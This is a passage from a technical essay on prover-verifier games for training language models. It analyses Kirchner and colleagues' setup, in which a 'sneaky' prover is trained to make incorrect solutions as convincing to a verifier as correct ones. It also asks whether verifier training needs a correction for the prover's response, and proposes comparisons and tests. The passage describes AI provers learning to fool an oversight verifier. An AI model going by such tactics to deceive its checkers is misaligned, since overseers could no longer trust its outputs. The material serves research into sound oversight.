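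In the experiments, the follower consistently did better than models trained by standard reinforcement learning from human feedback or by the simultaneous version of the game. The leader performed about as well as the simultaneous player. The follower could also improve answers written by models it had not trained with. Because the follower has the advantage of revising an existing answer, its success does not show that Stackelberg training makes a model better at writing a first answer.

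### Does training the follower for longer make the correction unnecessary?

There is a good theoretical case that repeated retraining can work without accounting for the follower's response. If a prover has found the most convincing message for each claim separately, the response correction is zero except at ties, as explained earlier. In the helpful-and-sneaky game, repeated retraining might settle at a point where the verifier makes no errors and neither prover can raise its reward. The verifier would then be sound, by the same argument as at the equilibrium, even though its training did not account for how the provers would respond.

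But the followers' training in these experiments stops well short of that point. In most rounds of the main run, Kirchner and colleagues stopped training the prover once incorrect sneaky solutions were as convincing as correct helpful ones. The attack is only starting to succeed then, so further training might have made the prover more convincing. They say that rounds with a fixed number of steps looked qualitatively similar, which is mild evidence that the stopping point did not matter much, but does not show that either kind of round reached a best response.

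In the decoupled game, the KL penalty is too weak to explain where the translators stop. With β = 0.001, an ideal translator would multiply the relative odds of two messages by e¹⁰⁰ when their rewards differ by 0.1. A translator trained for a few epochs cannot come close to this. How far it moves depends on how long it trains and which messages it happens to try, so the simple covariance formula for the correction would not describe its behaviour.

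Shared weights are another reason why the correction might not vanish. In Kirchner and colleagues' system, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round as the sneaky role improved. They suggest this happened because both roles share the same weights. If so, a verifier could benefit from a rule that directs more of the prover's capacity to the helpful role, but an ordinary supervised update does not train the verifier to find such a rule.

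### Does the missing correction explain the failures?

The evidence for this is weaker. Several of the failures have simpler explanations, and in two cases the researchers improved the results without anticipating the follower's response:

- When the helpful and sneaky provers developed separate styles, a different reward brought them back together.
- When the code verifier became too reluctant to accept programs, adding the correct decisions to its data greatly reduced the problem.

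The failures with very small and very large verifiers remain unexplained. A response gradient can't enable a small verifier to follow an argument that is too hard for it. It might help a large verifier avoid weaknesses that a similar prover could find, but nobody tested this in these experiments.

A correction would also be hard to add to the existing schedules, because it describes how the follower responds to a small change in the leader. In the round-based systems, the verifier retrains completely between prover responses, so it may change too much for that description to stay accurate. The designer would have to use smaller verifier updates and re-estimate the prover's response for each one.

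The rewards make differentiation even harder. Kirchner and colleagues give a fixed penalty to every solution that scores below the batch average, as do Kim and Lee. A slight change in the verifier's score for such a solution doesn't affect that solution's own reward unless the score crosses the average, at which point the reward jumps. Kim and Lee also divide the scores by their standard deviation, which causes the same problem as it does in GRPO. These choices help the follower learn, but they obscure how a small change in the leader's scores would affect the follower.

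Another limit is that a derivative taken before the sneaky prover abruptly switches styles doesn't predict the switch. Training the prover against a proposed verifier would reveal the change, but this requires another training run. In such cases, the leader needs to search the follower's responses more thoroughly, which a local gradient doesn't do.

### The comparisons that are missing

The most useful experiment would keep the game, the models and the total computing budget fixed, and compare three ways of spending that budget:

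1. Ordinary verifier updates with a short period of prover training.
2. Ordinary verifier updates with much longer prover training.
3. Verifier updates that include a response correction, with a short period of prover training.

If the second and third did equally well, extra follower training would be a practical replacement for the correction. Singh and colleagues came closest to this comparison when they trained the maths critic and solver from the previous section with and without a bilevel term. But those players shared a reward, and the researchers did not test training the solver for longer instead of adding the term.

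Designers could also measure whether the correction is large enough to matter before building a method to compute it. The round-based systems suit this test because every prover starts from the same weights. The designer would train one prover against the current verifier and another against a slightly altered copy, then test the altered verifier on both provers' solutions. Apart from noise, any difference in its error between the two sets comes from the prover's response. If the error is around 20 per cent, distinguishing a 2-percentage-point difference from sampling noise takes about 3,200 solutions from each prover. Reinforcement learning also varies from run to run, so the designer would need to repeat the whole comparison with several seeds.

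A verifier trained with a response correction may learn to exploit quirks or limited training in the prover it anticipates, as with the decoy messages in the earlier KL example. Its score against that prover could improve while its soundness gets worse. Each version of the verifier should therefore be tested against new provers that start from different weights, get more training and have no KL penalty.
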